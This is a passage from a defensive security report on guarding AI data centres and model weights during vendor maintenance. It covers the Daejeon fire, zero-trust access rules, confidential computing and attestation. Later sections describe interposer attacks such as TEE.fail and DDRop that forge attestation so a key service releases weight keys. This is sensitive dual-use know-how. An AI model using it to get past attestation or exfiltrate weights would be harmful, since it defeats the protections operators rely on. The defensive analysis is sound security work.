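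Claroty also examined the Tracer SC+, a controller made by the air-conditioning company Trane. SecurityWeek's *Critical HVAC and UPS Vulnerabilities Could Let Hackers Disrupt Data Centers* calls the controller widely deployed. Its flaws could let a remote attacker with no login take complete control of the building management system. Between them, these products control a hall's power and cooling, and cutting either can stop the hall.

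CISA's assessment of the Vertiv login flaw, reproduced in Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-46412* (2025), lists no attacks using the flaw but rates it as automatically exploitable. Operators had more than a year to install the new firmware before Claroty explained the effects, but they needed to check the version number. Exploit Intel's copy lists RDU101 versions before 1.9.0.0 as vulnerable, so someone who relied on it might have stopped at 1.9.0.0, while CISA tells operators to install 1.9.1.2.

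### The Daejeon fire

The most damaging recent example, the 2025 battery fire at South Korea's Daejeon centre, involved no attacker. It broke out while unlicensed subcontractors were at work, and it stopped all 709 government systems there. The work was meant to make the building safer by moving batteries from the server rooms back to the basement. The centre had opened in 2005 with a separate battery room there, but it had kept batteries in its server rooms since 2012 and used lithium-ion ones since 2014. Managers decided to move them after a battery fire at another Korean data centre in 2022.

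Talib places the start of the fire in the basement. The 국가인공지능전략위원회 review places it in a fifth-floor server room, which burned out completely. The review is probably right, because its reviewers had access to the officials involved.

An official first told reporters that the workers had shut off the power before disconnecting the cables (The Korea Times, 2025). A year later, state auditors found that the workers had cut power to only one of eight battery racks and had not properly insulated the cables (Herald Business, *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”*, 2026).

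The centre's managers had several chances to notice that something was wrong. Financial News' *BAI* (2026), which also summarises the audit, reports that one of the two main contractors missed all ten progress meetings between July and September. In August the other contractor's site manager told the centre that outside workers were coming, and nobody checked who employed them. The centre did not require a work plan or have the supervising firm review one. When the contractor said getting help from the battery manufacturer would be difficult, the centre accepted another company without checking its expertise.

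The response made the fire worse. It began at about 20:15, but staff did not cut power to the server room until 23:02. They had asked firefighters to avoid using water because they feared it would damage the computers, and the crews began spraying only at 23:13, by which time the battery fire was out of control.

Estimates of the loss depend on what is counted. The centre put it at 59.7 billion won (about $44 million) based on the equipment's market value, or 107 billion won based on replacement cost. An analysis for the auditors put it at 351.1 billion won (roughly $260 million), of which 101.7 billion won was direct damage. The rest covered lost files, officials' lost working time and the cost to the public. The value of people's time is uncertain, but the centre's figures leave out most of the harm the outage caused.

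A government storage service permanently lost about 858 terabytes of files because it had no off-site copy. Herald Business reports that 237 of the 709 systems kept the original data and the backup in the same server room. An AI developer that stores every saved state of a training run in one hall is taking a similar risk. A second copy of the weights also has to be guarded, but keeping an encrypted copy at another protected site seems worth the trouble.

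The government has since changed its rules. Standards in force since February 2026 require fire-resistant walls between batteries and computers. Bidders for public work on lithium batteries must now have relevant experience, according to 이데일리's *제2의 국자원 화재, 제도적으로 막는다* (2026). In August the fire agency announced inspections of 163 public and private data centres, 김 (2026) reports in *소방청, 전국 데이터센터 163곳 화재안전조사…배터리·전기설비 집중 점검*. The Daejeon centre is due to close by 2030.

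Checks that prevent accidents during electrical work also defend against a saboteur posing as a careless worker, and they are easier to justify to a finance department than checks aimed only at sabotage.

### Keeping control inside the building

The building systems should have their own network, with separate accounts and no route to the servers or their management controllers. Ascierto and Traver found that separate mechanical, electrical and control systems can be prohibitively expensive in buildings that share their plant with other occupants. A purpose-built AI facility avoids most of that expense if its designers separate the networks before construction.

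Complete separation has a drawback, because servers that learn quickly of a cooling failure can reduce their power and gain time. The plant can send them a simple warning over a one-way link or a single wire. The servers don't need to send anything back, and a false warning would only slow the work down.

Staff also need to be able to run the pumps, valves and breakers by hand, with a physical switch that makes the equipment ignore network commands. Manual control helps with recovery over hours or days, but staff can't reach a pump within 35 seconds. For the first minute, the hall depends on how the controllers behave when they lose contact with the BMS or receive a dangerous command. A pump controller should keep the pump running at a safe speed and reject commands that would take the flow below a set minimum. Remote shutdown of a UPS is rarely necessary, so operators should disable it where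 the product allows. Limits built into the wiring are safer than limits in software, which an attacker with enough access could change.

Contractors should change only one of a pair of redundant units at a time, and staff should watch the changed unit for at least a day before anyone touches the second. This slows down upgrades, but a bad or malicious update then leaves half the equipment untouched. The operator should also keep its own copy of every controller's program and, after each visit, compare it with the one that is running.

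Before electrical work begins, someone not employed by the contractor should test each circuit with a meter. At Daejeon, that test would have found seven battery racks with the power still on. The test takes a few minutes per rack and needs an electrician, so an ordinary security escort could not do it.

Vendor accounts should work only during an agreed window, and staff should supervise their use as they would any other remote support session. The best time for this is when the hall is running few jobs, or just after a training job has saved its state. Outside the window, staff should leave the remote access line unplugged, as they would for server support.

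### The case for remote monitoring

Operators object that cutting off the vendor would cause more outages than it prevents. DatacenterDynamics' *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking* reports the view that real-time monitoring of flow, pressure and temperature, with automatic failover, is critical to keeping liquid-cooled systems running. Pumps and filters tend to deteriorate gradually, and a manufacturer that sees thousands of them can recognise a failing one earlier than the operator of a single site can. The objection is strong because equipment faults are common, while publicly known sabotage of data centres is very rare.

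However, it supports monitoring more than remote control. Automatic failover runs on controllers inside the building and does not need the vendor. When the coolant lasts 35 seconds, an engineer in another city will probably not have read the alarm before failover has succeeded or failed. The vendor is more useful for spotting slow changes over days or weeks, which it can do with a copy of the readings. That copy can leave through a data diode or on a drive, as support bundles do. The operator should redact it first, because a hall's power use can reveal when a large training run starts and stops.

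A site without remote control would still lose some benefits, such as having the vendor adjust a badly tuned valve at three in the morning. It would need a qualified person on duty instead. Covering one post around the clock takes at least five full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours. A small data centre may reasonably decide that remote control is worth the risk. For a site with 100,000 GPUs, five more salaries are a minor expense, and those technicians can also supervise the contractors.

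## Zero-trust rules for maintenance work

A technician who has passed the guards and logged in to one machine can often reach many others, because many networks give broad access to anyone already inside. Zero trust is a security approach in which the operator checks every request for access, wherever it comes from, and allows only what the task needs. It suits repairs because each one has a named machine, a purpose and an end. But it has limits there too, because a technician can touch the equipment as well as log in to it.

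### What zero trust requires

John Kindervag coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester, but an industry group called the Jericho Forum was already publicising the weaknesses of perimeter defences in 2004. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) sets out NIST's version, which asks designers to assume that an attacker is already on the network. It compares perimeter defence to an airport where everybody who has passed the security checkpoint mixes freely near the gates. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each gate.

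They list seven tenets, which apply to maintenance roughly as follows:

- Every device and service is a resource to protect, down to a BMC or a pump controller.
- Communication needs the same protection inside the building as outside it.
- Each session needs its own permission, with the fewest privileges that will do the job. Permission for one server gives no access to the next.
- The decision depends on current conditions, such as who is asking, the state of their device and the time.
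- The operator monitors the condition of every device and may refuse one with known flaws.
- Checks on identity and permission come before access begins, and the operator can repeat them during the session.
- The operator collects data on devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve the rules.

Rose and colleagues call the tenets an ideal and accept that an organisation may not implement all of them in their purest form.

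### How the system decides

Three components handle the request. A policy engine applies the operator's rules and allows or refuses it. A policy administrator then opens or closes the connection accordingly, and can issue a password or other credential that works only for that session. An enforcement point between the user and the machine blocks any connection that the administrator has not opened.

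The enforcement point can be software on the protected machine or a gateway in front of it. Few operators could install software on a BMC, so a gateway at the edge of the out-of-band network is more practical. Rose and colleagues warn that a gateway in front of a group of machines may not protect each one individually, so the operator still has to stop the BMCs from communicating with each other.

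Suppose a server keeps crashing and an engineer from its manufacturer needs to collect logs from its BMC. Before the visit, staff move the server's work elsewhere and open a ticket that names the engineer, the server, NVDebug as the tool and a window from 14:00 to 16:00. At 14:05 the engineer logs in to the site's own laptop with a personal account and a hardware key. The laptop requests a connection to the BMC, and the gateway holds the request while the policy engine compares it with the ticket. The policy engine also checks that the laptop is running the software staff last installed from a trusted copy.

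Everything matches, so the policy administrator sets a temporary password on the BMC and opens a path to it only from that laptop. The gateway records the session. At 16:00, or earlier if staff close the ticket, the administrator closes the path and changes the password. This is just-in-time access, and no technician has to remember to revoke it. A session broker of the kind used for remote support can do the work of both the gateway and the administrator.

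The table changes one condition at a time and leaves the rest of the request as it was.

| What changes | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague comes in the engineer's place | Refuse | The manufacturer has not confirmed this person's name |
| Staff closed the ticket yesterday | Refuse | No current job justifies the access |
| The engineer connects a personal laptop | Refuse | The operator does not know what is on it |
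| The site's laptop contains an unknown program | Refuse until staff reinstall its software | The laptop is no longer in a known state |
| The request is for the neighbouring server | Refuse and alert the escort | The ticket covers one machine |
| The server is still running a training job | Wait | A mistake would interrupt the job |
| The engineer wants to write new firmware | Wait for a second person's approval | The change could outlast the visit |
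| The job is unfinished at 16:00 | Close the session | More time needs a new approval |

An ordinary password would probably have worked in most of these cases. The firmware request shows the difference best, because the engineer, laptop, server and hour are all acceptable and only the action is more dangerous.

The policy engine relies on the ticket, so anyone who can create a false ticket can obtain a genuine session. The approver should therefore confirm the fault independently and should not be the person who requested the visit.

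### Rules or scores

The example uses fixed rules, and the engineer must satisfy all of them. Rose and colleagues also describe engines that add up a score. Suppose an operator gives 30 points for a confirmed identity, 25 for a healthy laptop, 20 for a valid ticket, 15 for being in the right room and 10 for normal past behaviour, and allows access at 75. An engineer without a ticket still scores 80 and gets in. The operator could raise the threshold to 85, but an engineer in the wrong room would score 85 and still get in.

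Scores are more flexible and can take account of a person's history. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If the officer suddenly opens more than 100, the system can raise an alert, even though each request is allowed on its own. They recommend using history where the equipment allows it.

That advice works better for the operator's own staff than for visitors. An engineer who comes twice a year has almost no record of past behaviour, and urgent repairs often happen at odd hours on unfamiliar machines. For maintenance, it seems safer to make the identity, ticket, laptop and server fixed requirements, and to add a check when behaviour is unusual but never remove one because behaviour is good.

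Either type of engine will refuse some legitimate requests at first, and Rose and colleagues expect a period of tuning. Commissioning is a good time to tune the engine because vendors are making many requests and the facility does not yet hold a valuable model.

### Linking the badge to the login

The operator can also require the engineer to be in the server hall during the session. When the engineer badges in, the door system sends the policy engine the person, the door and the time. The engine allows the session only while the engineer and the escort are both in the hall. If either badges out, the administrator pauses the session. Somebody who steals the engineer's password and uses it from an office in the same building would fail the check.

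*Zero Trust for Operational Technology*, guidance published in November 2025 by the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), suggests combining digital login checks with physical confirmation of identity. It treats card readers as a form of authentication and interlocking doors as the physical equivalent of dividing a network into small segments.

Badge records track cards rather than people, so borrowed cards and tailgating would mislead the policy engine. The link therefore works best where door systems already count people and sound an alarm when someone fails to badge out.

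Linking the systems also connects the door network to the network that controls access to the servers. A one-way link for badge messages keeps an intruder in the door system from reaching the policy engine, but the intruder could still send false messages, so a badge record should be only one of several conditions for access. If the door system fails, a guard can confirm by phone who is in the room.

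### How much exposure the time limit removes

An account that is always open can be used 8,760 hours a year. If a vendor makes 12 four-hour visits a year and the account works only during them, it is open for just 48 hours. Someone who tried a stolen password at a random time would then have about a 1 in 180 chance of finding the account open.

However, a thief could wait for the next visit, which would be about two weeks away on average if the visits were evenly spaced. Changing the password after every session makes the stolen one useless by then. The thief would have to steal the new password during a visit and use it before the visit ended. An operator that opens and closes an account on schedule but keeps the same password gets much less protection than one would expect from the 0.5% figure.

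The figure also applies to only one vendor's account. A site with 100,000 GPUs might need eight vendor visits a day, as estimated earlier. At three hours each, those visits total 24 hours of sessions a day, so on average one session is open at any moment. An attacker who could exploit any vendor's session would rarely have to wait. At that scale, restricting each session to one server probably protects the site more than restricting how long the session lasts.

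Even a short session is long enough to steal a model, because a 10-gigabit network link can carry a terabyte in about 13 minutes. The gateway should limit how much data leaves during a session as well as how long the session lasts. A limit of a few gigabytes would be enough for most support bundles.

These limits don't prevent an approved person from doing harm with approved access. If the ticket allows a firmware update and the engineer installs an altered version, the request passes every check in the example. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious insider, or an attacker with valid credentials, may still reach whatever the account permits. The 0.5% figure measures open hours, not remaining risk. Nobody knows how much of the risk from vendor accounts comes from misuse within approved sessions, but if it were half, cutting the other half by 99.5% would reduce the total by slightly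 less than half. The operator still needs a knowledgeable escort, inspection of parts and a second approver for dangerous changes.

### Equipment that cannot identify its users

Many power and cooling controllers cannot tell one user from another. Two recent US government guides address this problem. In July 2025 the Defense Department ordered its organisations to bring all their systems, including OT, up to a minimum level of zero trust, and guidance published that November explains how to do so for OT. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, the guidance contains 105 activities, 84 of which belong to the minimum level. In April 2026 CISA and four other agencies and departments, including the Department of War, published a second guide, which any organisation with OT can use.

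The later guide, CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), rejects applying office security tools wholesale to OT. Automatic scans can knock old controllers offline, and encryption can delay time-critical commands. The agencies generally consider proving who sent a command more important than keeping it secret. Signing commands is also less likely than encrypting them to stop the plant, because equipment that communicates unencrypted can keep working after a certificate expires.

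For controllers that have no user accounts, CISA strongly recommends a jump host, a well-protected computer that provides the only remote route into the control network. An engineer logs in to it under their own name with a second factor, and it passes their commands to the controller. The controller still cannot identify the user, but the jump host keeps a record. If several people must share a controller's password, the operator can store it in a digital vault that changes it regularly.

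A jump host controls only the traffic that passes through it. Someone who plugs a cable into the controller's service port, or turns a valve by hand, makes no request that a policy engine could refuse. Physical access to servers bypasses the policy engine in the same way. This is the most serious limit on zero trust for maintenance. The Department of War acknowledges that its controls may not be enough once an attacker has physical access, and leaves physical security managers to prevent that access.

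The department requires sites to block unauthorised serial and console connections, through either a technical control or a procedure. An AI facility could disable its service ports by default, or put them behind locked covers and have staff issue the keys against a ticket. The department also allows only government-supplied equipment to connect to OT, unless a commander approves an exception. A private operator can apply the same rule by allowing only its own laptops to connect.

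A few critical controllers may be safest with no network access. Rose and colleagues mention allowing access to a resource only through a directly connected terminal, but consider this too restrictive in most cases. The restriction is more reasonable for a controller that a technician adjusts twice a year than for a BMC that administrators use every day.

### Sites without cloud services

Many zero-trust products check identities through a cloud service, which a sealed facility cannot reach. Rose and colleagues surveyed vendors for their 2020 guide and found that most products relied on the cloud to keep working during a failure. A sealed facility has to run its own identity system, certificate service and policy engine, with a backup of each. It also needs a reliable clock, because sessions could open early or stay open too long if the time is wrong.

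The local identity system will not reflect outside changes made since its last update. If a manufacturer dismisses an engineer on Monday, the facility may still accept that person's hardware key on Tuesday. Staff can reduce this risk by phoning the manufacturer on the morning of each visit. They can bring in reports of recent attacks and software flaws the same way as other files, although the reports will be a few days old.

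The Department of War says isolated systems also need zero trust, because insiders, service laptops and storage media can carry an attack across the air gap. It lets a site omit an activity that makes no sense on an isolated system, such as receiving live threat reports, if the site documents why.

The two guides differ in emphasis on whether OT should share an identity system with office computers. The department expects sites to start with local systems and eventually connect them to its wider ones, once they have dealt with the risks. CISA warns against directly connecting OT and office identity systems, because intruders who steal office credentials can use a shared system to move into OT. CISA's advice is clearly better for a sealed AI facility. Separate accounts take some administrative time, but a shared identity system would be a latent access path into the whole site.

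### Emergency access

Strict access rules can be dangerous when equipment is failing. If a hall's coolant lasts 35 seconds, automatic controls have to prevent overheating, because nobody could log in and get approval in time. Staff may still need urgent access in the following minutes and hours. The same fault could also shut down the servers that run the policy engine, so the engine should have its own power and cooling.

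CISA treats emergency access to OT as essential. Operators often provide it through a "break-glass" account, which bypasses the normal approval process and makes any use obvious. CISA recommends written procedures, time-limited accounts and strict auditing. An AI facility could keep the password in a sealed envelope in a safe that two people must open together. Opening the safe would alert the security team, and staff would change the password afterwards.

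The Department of War requires control equipment to be able to return to older, insecure protocols when necessary for a critical mission. It also asks for safeguards against misuse. These matter because an attacker could fake an emergency to get staff to switch off their own protection.

An operator can limit this danger by giving each emergency account only the permissions that its emergency requires. An account for a cooling failure must be able to start pumps, open valves and shut down servers. It does not need permission to read a server's storage or install firmware, and no physical emergency requires anyone to copy the model weights out of the building. With these limits, an attacker who faked a cooling failure might still shut down the hall but could not use the account to reach the model weights.

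Frequent use of the emergency account would suggest that ordinary approval takes too long. CISA warns that just-in-time access must arrive promptly, or staff will find unofficial ways around it. The operator should review every use and practise the procedure at least once a year, since staff might otherwise rely on an envelope that contains an outdated password.

### Approvers who click through

Human approval protects the facility only if the approver reads the request. Eight visits a day with five requests each would produce 40 decisions, which would take two hours at three minutes each. If the policy required approval for every command and each visit involved 100 commands, one person on an eight-hour shift would have 36 seconds for each, and few people could judge technical commands that quickly all day.

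Rose and colleagues found no rigorous study of how people behave in a zero-trust workplace. They cite research on security fatigue, in which constant prompts and rules reduce people's productivity, and on extra login steps, which some employees readily accept and others resent. The subjects of these studies were people who have to pass security checks, and approvers might behave differently. The research therefore gives reason to suspect that approvers would start to approve requests without checking them, but it does not establish how often.

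The operator can solve this the same way as for AI agents, by letting the approved ticket cover routine steps and still requiring human approval for dangerous ones. Guo and Tomlinson likewise recommend that AI data centres require a person's final approval for critical actions, though their main example is the release of an AI model rather than a repair.

An operator can test its approvers by occasionally inserting false requests, such as ones for the wrong server or with an expired ticket, and counting how many they accept. To keep the test safe, the system must block these requests even if an approver accepts them. If approvers accept a quarter of them, the operator should not count human approval as a strong defence.

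### The policy system as a target

The policy engine and administrator become two of the most valuable targets in the facility. Rose and colleagues note that a person who can edit the engine's rules may make unapproved changes, and that a compromised policy administrator could open connections that the rules forbid. Attackers have already used a stolen BeyondTrust key to turn the company's access software against its customers. An intruder could also read the rules to learn which accounts can reach the most sensitive machines.

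No single person should be able to change the rules. An operator can require two administrators to approve each change, run the policy engine on a network that technicians cannot reach, and copy the engine's records to storage that those administrators cannot alter. A vendor that maintains the policy engine should have no standing account on it.

Automation needs similar limits. Rose and colleagues warn that a software agent may log in with a simple key where a human administrator would need a second factor, and that an attacker might trick the agent into granting access. An operator could let an AI agent check tickets for errors or refuse a doubtful request, but should be cautious about letting the agent approve access or edit the rules.

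The operator also has to decide what happens if the policy system fails. For servers, the gateway should refuse new sessions. Repairs will stop, but an operator with spare machines can tolerate a delay of hours or days. If the gateway allowed every session during a failure, an attacker could get in by crashing the policy system. Cooling and power equipment should keep running under local control, with the break-glass account available to staff on site.

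### Evidence that it works

There is little public evidence on how well zero trust prevents attacks. In 2020 Rose and colleagues wrote that the available products were not mature enough for widespread adoption and that measures of success still had to be developed. In 2022 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, was still asking what performance goals and measures would justify investment in zero trust.

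NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* describes example systems that the agency has since worked on with 24 collaborators. These examples help an operator connect products from different companies, but they do not measure how often the resulting system would stop a capable attacker.

Government audits have concentrated on planning. In a 2022 review, the GAO recommended that the Secret Service update its zero-trust implementation plan. The Defense Department inspector general's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025) examined whether the department had met Congress's requirements to develop a zero-trust strategy, principles and architecture. An agency could pass such an audit and still have a network that an intruder could cross easily. Counting how many of the 84 minimum OT activities a site has completed would have the same weakness.

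The argument for zero trust therefore depends mainly on how it works and on what has happened without it. At Target, for example, consultants reportedly reached the tills through a deli scale, and an enforcement point in front of the tills should have blocked them. This inference is plausible, but it comes from one badly protected company and does not show how much zero trust would add at a site that already separates its networks.

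Attackers will also adapt, though Rose and colleagues leave open how. They suggest that attackers might put more effort into defeating second login factors or target the parts of an organisation that still use older defences. In an AI facility, those parts are likely to include the power and cooling equipment.

An operator can gather its own evidence fairly cheaply by giving penetration testers a valid engineer's account, a site laptop and a ticket for one server, then counting how many other machines they reach. Running the test before and after the new rules take effect would be more informative than any existing audit. The operator should also record how long legitimate engineers wait for access, because long delays encourage staff to bypass the system.

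### Pairing zero trust with trusted hardware

Zero trust still depends on trusting some equipment. The policy engine checks whether the service laptop is healthy, usually by relying on a report from software on the laptop itself. Malware that controls the laptop's firmware could send a false report, just as the iLOBleed implant faked a firmware update.

Guo and Tomlinson therefore recommend combining zero trust with a hardware root of trust, a component that checks software before it runs and is hard for an attacker to alter. The laptop can use this component to sign a report of the software it has loaded, and the policy engine can compare the report with the approved versions. Repaired servers can provide the same kind of report before they rejoin a cluster. These checks make it much harder to secretly replace approved software, though the approved software may still have flaws.

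Guo and Tomlinson go too far when they write that zero trust prevents an attacker from stealing a model even if one component is compromised. That may be true if the component is a service laptop with access to one empty server, but not if it is the policy administrator or a server running the model with its weights readable in memory. Their other recommendation, confidential computing, addresses the case of the running server by hiding data in use from the people who operate the machine.

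## Designs that deny operators access to data

Zero trust limits which servers an engineer can log in to, but an engineer with administrator rights can still read everything on the server named in the ticket. Another approach is to build servers that people can restart, test and repair without being able to read the data inside. The owner of a model keeps the weights encrypted and gives the key only to a machine that can show what hardware it has and what software it is running. If this works, a dishonest technician cannot take a model from a server, although they can still break the server.

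### From power-on to the key

The process begins with secure boot. When the server starts, a component that the manufacturer locked at the factory checks the digital signature on the first piece of firmware. That firmware checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. If a signature is wrong, the server stops. Secure boot keeps out unsigned software but may accept an old signed version with known flaws, so the hardware also records a hash of each program it loads, a value that changes if the program changes at all.

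Attestation lets another computer check this record. A key service, which holds the key that decrypts the weights, sends the server a random number. The server's chip returns a report containing that number and the hashes, signed with a secret key that should never leave the chip. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. If the hashes match an approved list, the key service sends the decryption key, encrypted so that only this server can read it.

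The server then has to keep the weights secret while it uses them. Normally the hypervisor, the program that divides a physical server into virtual machines, can read the memory of all of them, and so can its administrators. Confidential computing prevents this by having the processor encrypt each protected virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never has. Intel sells this protection as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP.

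NVIDIA extends confidential computing to GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the link between processor and GPU and the links among GPUs. The GPU releases its session keys only after the whole attestation chain has passed.

This should also make diagnostic files safer. If the server crashes, a dump of the host's memory should contain the protected machine's data only in encrypted form. But engineers trying to explain the crash can't read that data either.

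### Following a replaced accelerator

Suppose a visiting engineer has replaced the board that holds a server's eight GPUs. Staff moved the server's work elsewhere before the visit, so the server no longer has a key to the model weights. The engineer can still switch it on, run stress tests and read the fault counters, because none of these tasks requires a model.

The key service does not yet recognise the new GPUs. Staff should have added the new GPUs' identities to the site's inventory, using a list the manufacturer sent separately from the board, and deleted those of the old GPUs. After the tests, staff restart the server, and the processor and GPUs each produce a report. The key service checks the manufacturer's signatures, the firmware versions, the inventory and the random number. If everything matches, the server receives the key, loads the encrypted weights and rejoins the cluster.

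The most common failure will probably be outdated firmware rather than tampering. A spare board may have spent months in storage, and the key service will reject it if its firmware is older than the approved version. Staff can avoid the resulting delay by updating spares in advance. Servers also need the key service whenever they restart, so the operator needs a second copy of it with separate power.

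A valid attestation report identifies the software that the chips loaded, but it does not show whether somebody has attached a device to the board. *PAL\*M* (2026), an attestation scheme for large models, treats tapped memory and physically swapped GPUs as out of scope. This limit is reasonable for a research paper, but repair engineers swap GPUs as part of their job.

An attestation report does not show where the server is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attacks that silently divert an attested connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. In a sealed facility, an attacker would first need a compromised machine on the internal network, which a badly supervised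 repair could provide.

### Nitro and Private Cloud Compute

Cloud companies have applied similar ideas to their own staff. AWS's Nitro System moves a server's networking, storage and management functions onto separate hardware. AWS advertises "zero operator access", meaning that no employee, however senior, has a way to log in to the host or read a customer's data, even for maintenance.

The security consultancy NCC Group reviewed the system's architecture and administrative interfaces for AWS and found no gaps in the design that would undermine these claims. The review is good evidence that AWS has not built a way for its staff to access data, but it does not show what someone could do with an open server and the right tools.

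Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests from Apple devices. As Apple described it in 2024, the servers have no remote command line for administrators, and a user's device sends a request only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Outside researchers can inspect that software. Apple also photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the case and activating a tamper switch, then checks the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process.

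The photographs are the part most relevant to maintenance because they deal with changes that attestation cannot detect. A server opened for repair would presumably need the same inspection again. Apple designs the chips, servers and software, which makes this much easier for it than for a developer that rents one company's machines with another company's chips in them.

### Weight enclaves and one-way links

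The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues asks for more than current commercial chips provide. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, they note, memory isolation and code checking depend on the processor's confidential-computing protection. An attacker who breaks that protection may therefore defeat the GPU's as well. They want each accelerator to control its own memory, blocking the host server's access before decrypting anything and encrypting the results before restoring that access.

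A compromised server could also combine permitted operations, each harmless by itself, into a sequence that copies out the weights. To prevent this, the accelerator's firmware could enforce an approved order, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Alternatively, the developer could merge operations into larger blocks and verify that these blocks cannot leak data. The draft lists as an open question whether either method is feasible for ordinary AI work. Chipmakers would also need years to add the hardware features, so developers would have to request them long before buying the chips.

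The draft's "weight enclaves" limit the damage if these protections fail. An enclave is an isolated part of the air-gapped network, and only its systems can access the most sensitive weights directly. It runs only software that the developer has tested and signed, and nobody may write code in it interactively. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and larger transfers must go out on encrypted physical media.

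The draft sets no figure for the cap, but one megabit per second would allow 10.8 GB a day, so copying a two-terabyte model would take about 185 days. At four bytes per token, the same link could carry about 31,000 tokens of text a second, which is enough for many research uses but perhaps not for a large public service. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output it has to send, and suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answers.

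The support bundles from eight crashes a day, about 16 GB in total, would exceed this allowance. The operator would have to shorten the bundles or carry them out on drives, which would make the checks on outgoing media more important.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a narrower design for SL5 facilities that run finished models but do not train them. Strict partitions divide the system, data diodes restrict information to one direction, and mathematical proofs verify the protocols that connect the partitions. The software is fixed, and few people may touch the equipment. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that these constraints make them unsuitable for many other uses.

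RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, but now thinks developers could build these sites with proven technology. The two judgements are compatible because a building with fixed software and a single purpose is much easier to defend than a research cluster. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so the claim is still a forecast. Fixed software also complicates repairs, because a vendor could not simply bring a new version of its diagnostic tool, and the operator might have to replace whole servers and diagnose them elsewhere.

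### A circuit board in the memory slot

All of these designs depend on hardware to protect secrets, but chipmakers do not promise that commercial chips will resist physical attacks. Since 2025, researchers have shown that such attacks can be cheap. In each of the four studies below, they placed a small circuit board called an interposer between a server's memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory generation | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
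|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 (older) | Up to about $1,000 | Attestation keys from SGX, an earlier Intel protection scheme |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to memory that SGX protects; the attack also broke AMD's SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 (current) | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from SGX and TDX, and signing keys from a protected machine on an AMD server |
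| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | On TDX, a victim's memory and the ability to forge attestation |

The first two costs come from Keysight (2025) and KU Leuven, and the others from the researchers' own papers. DDRop's $159 covers parts but not labour or research. But its designers have published the circuit plans and firmware, so an attacker would not have to repeat most of that research.

The attacks exploit a compromise in how servers encrypt memory. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted value until the key changes. Someone who can watch the memory can therefore learn to recognise values without breaking the encryption. The processor also cannot check that a value is the latest one, so an attacker can make it accept old data. Intel's memory encryption for consumer chips was stronger. Chuang, Seto and colleagues write in *TEE.fail* (2026)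 that Intel weakened the server version to increase the protected memory from 512 MB to one terabyte.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the hardware as able to detect replayed data. It may detect replays by software on the host, but DDRop shows that it does not detect replays by an interposer.

None of these interposers can read a GPU's own memory, which is inside the chip package and has no slot for an interposer. TEE.fail gets around the GPU's protection by attacking attestation. With a key stolen from an Intel processor, Chuang and colleagues could forge that processor's attestation reports and present a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. Applications accepted the two reports together while running with no protection. In an AI facility, a key service that accepted them would release the key to the model weights.

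The attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) requires one brief visit to fit the interposer, as well as control of the server's hypervisor and startup firmware. After the visit, the rest of the attack runs in software. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) gives three minutes for TEE.fail, which also requires a compromised operating system. A three-hour repair leaves plenty of time for either, and *DDRop* names contractors with access to the racks as one possible route.

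The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers switched a protected machine into debug mode, copied its memory and then restored the original data, leaving no sign of tampering on the machine.

### The chipmakers' replies

Intel and AMD do not dispute the 2025 results. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM that physical attacks of this type were outside the scope of its memory encryption, as it had stated in 2021, and that it did not plan to list them as a flaw. It kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also considers physical attacks out of scope and plans no mitigation, as stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). NVIDIA learned of TEE.fail in June 2025 and was reportedly preparing a statement that autumn, according to Cybersecurity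 Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

Intel suggested a partial remedy, an optional mode that adds a cryptographic check to memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode would stop DDRop from reading other customers' machines, but an attacker could still start a malicious machine and forge its attestation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the underlying encryption on existing processors with an update, so these attacks will probably remain possible as long as the current servers are in use.

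The chipmakers' position is consistent but awkward for customers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's scheme, explains that customers need not trust whoever operates the hypervisor but must trust whoever physically hosts the running hardware. Both are usually the same cloud company. The scheme is also meant to protect against technicians who handle switched-off hardware, but a technician could fit an interposer to a server while it was off, and the attack would begin once the server was running.

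Tamper-resistant chips might eventually help. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building protection into the back of the silicon, apparently for its Versal line and not for its AI accelerators. Such protection would not stop an interposer, which attacks the connection between processor and memory without touching the chip.

### Attacks that need no visit

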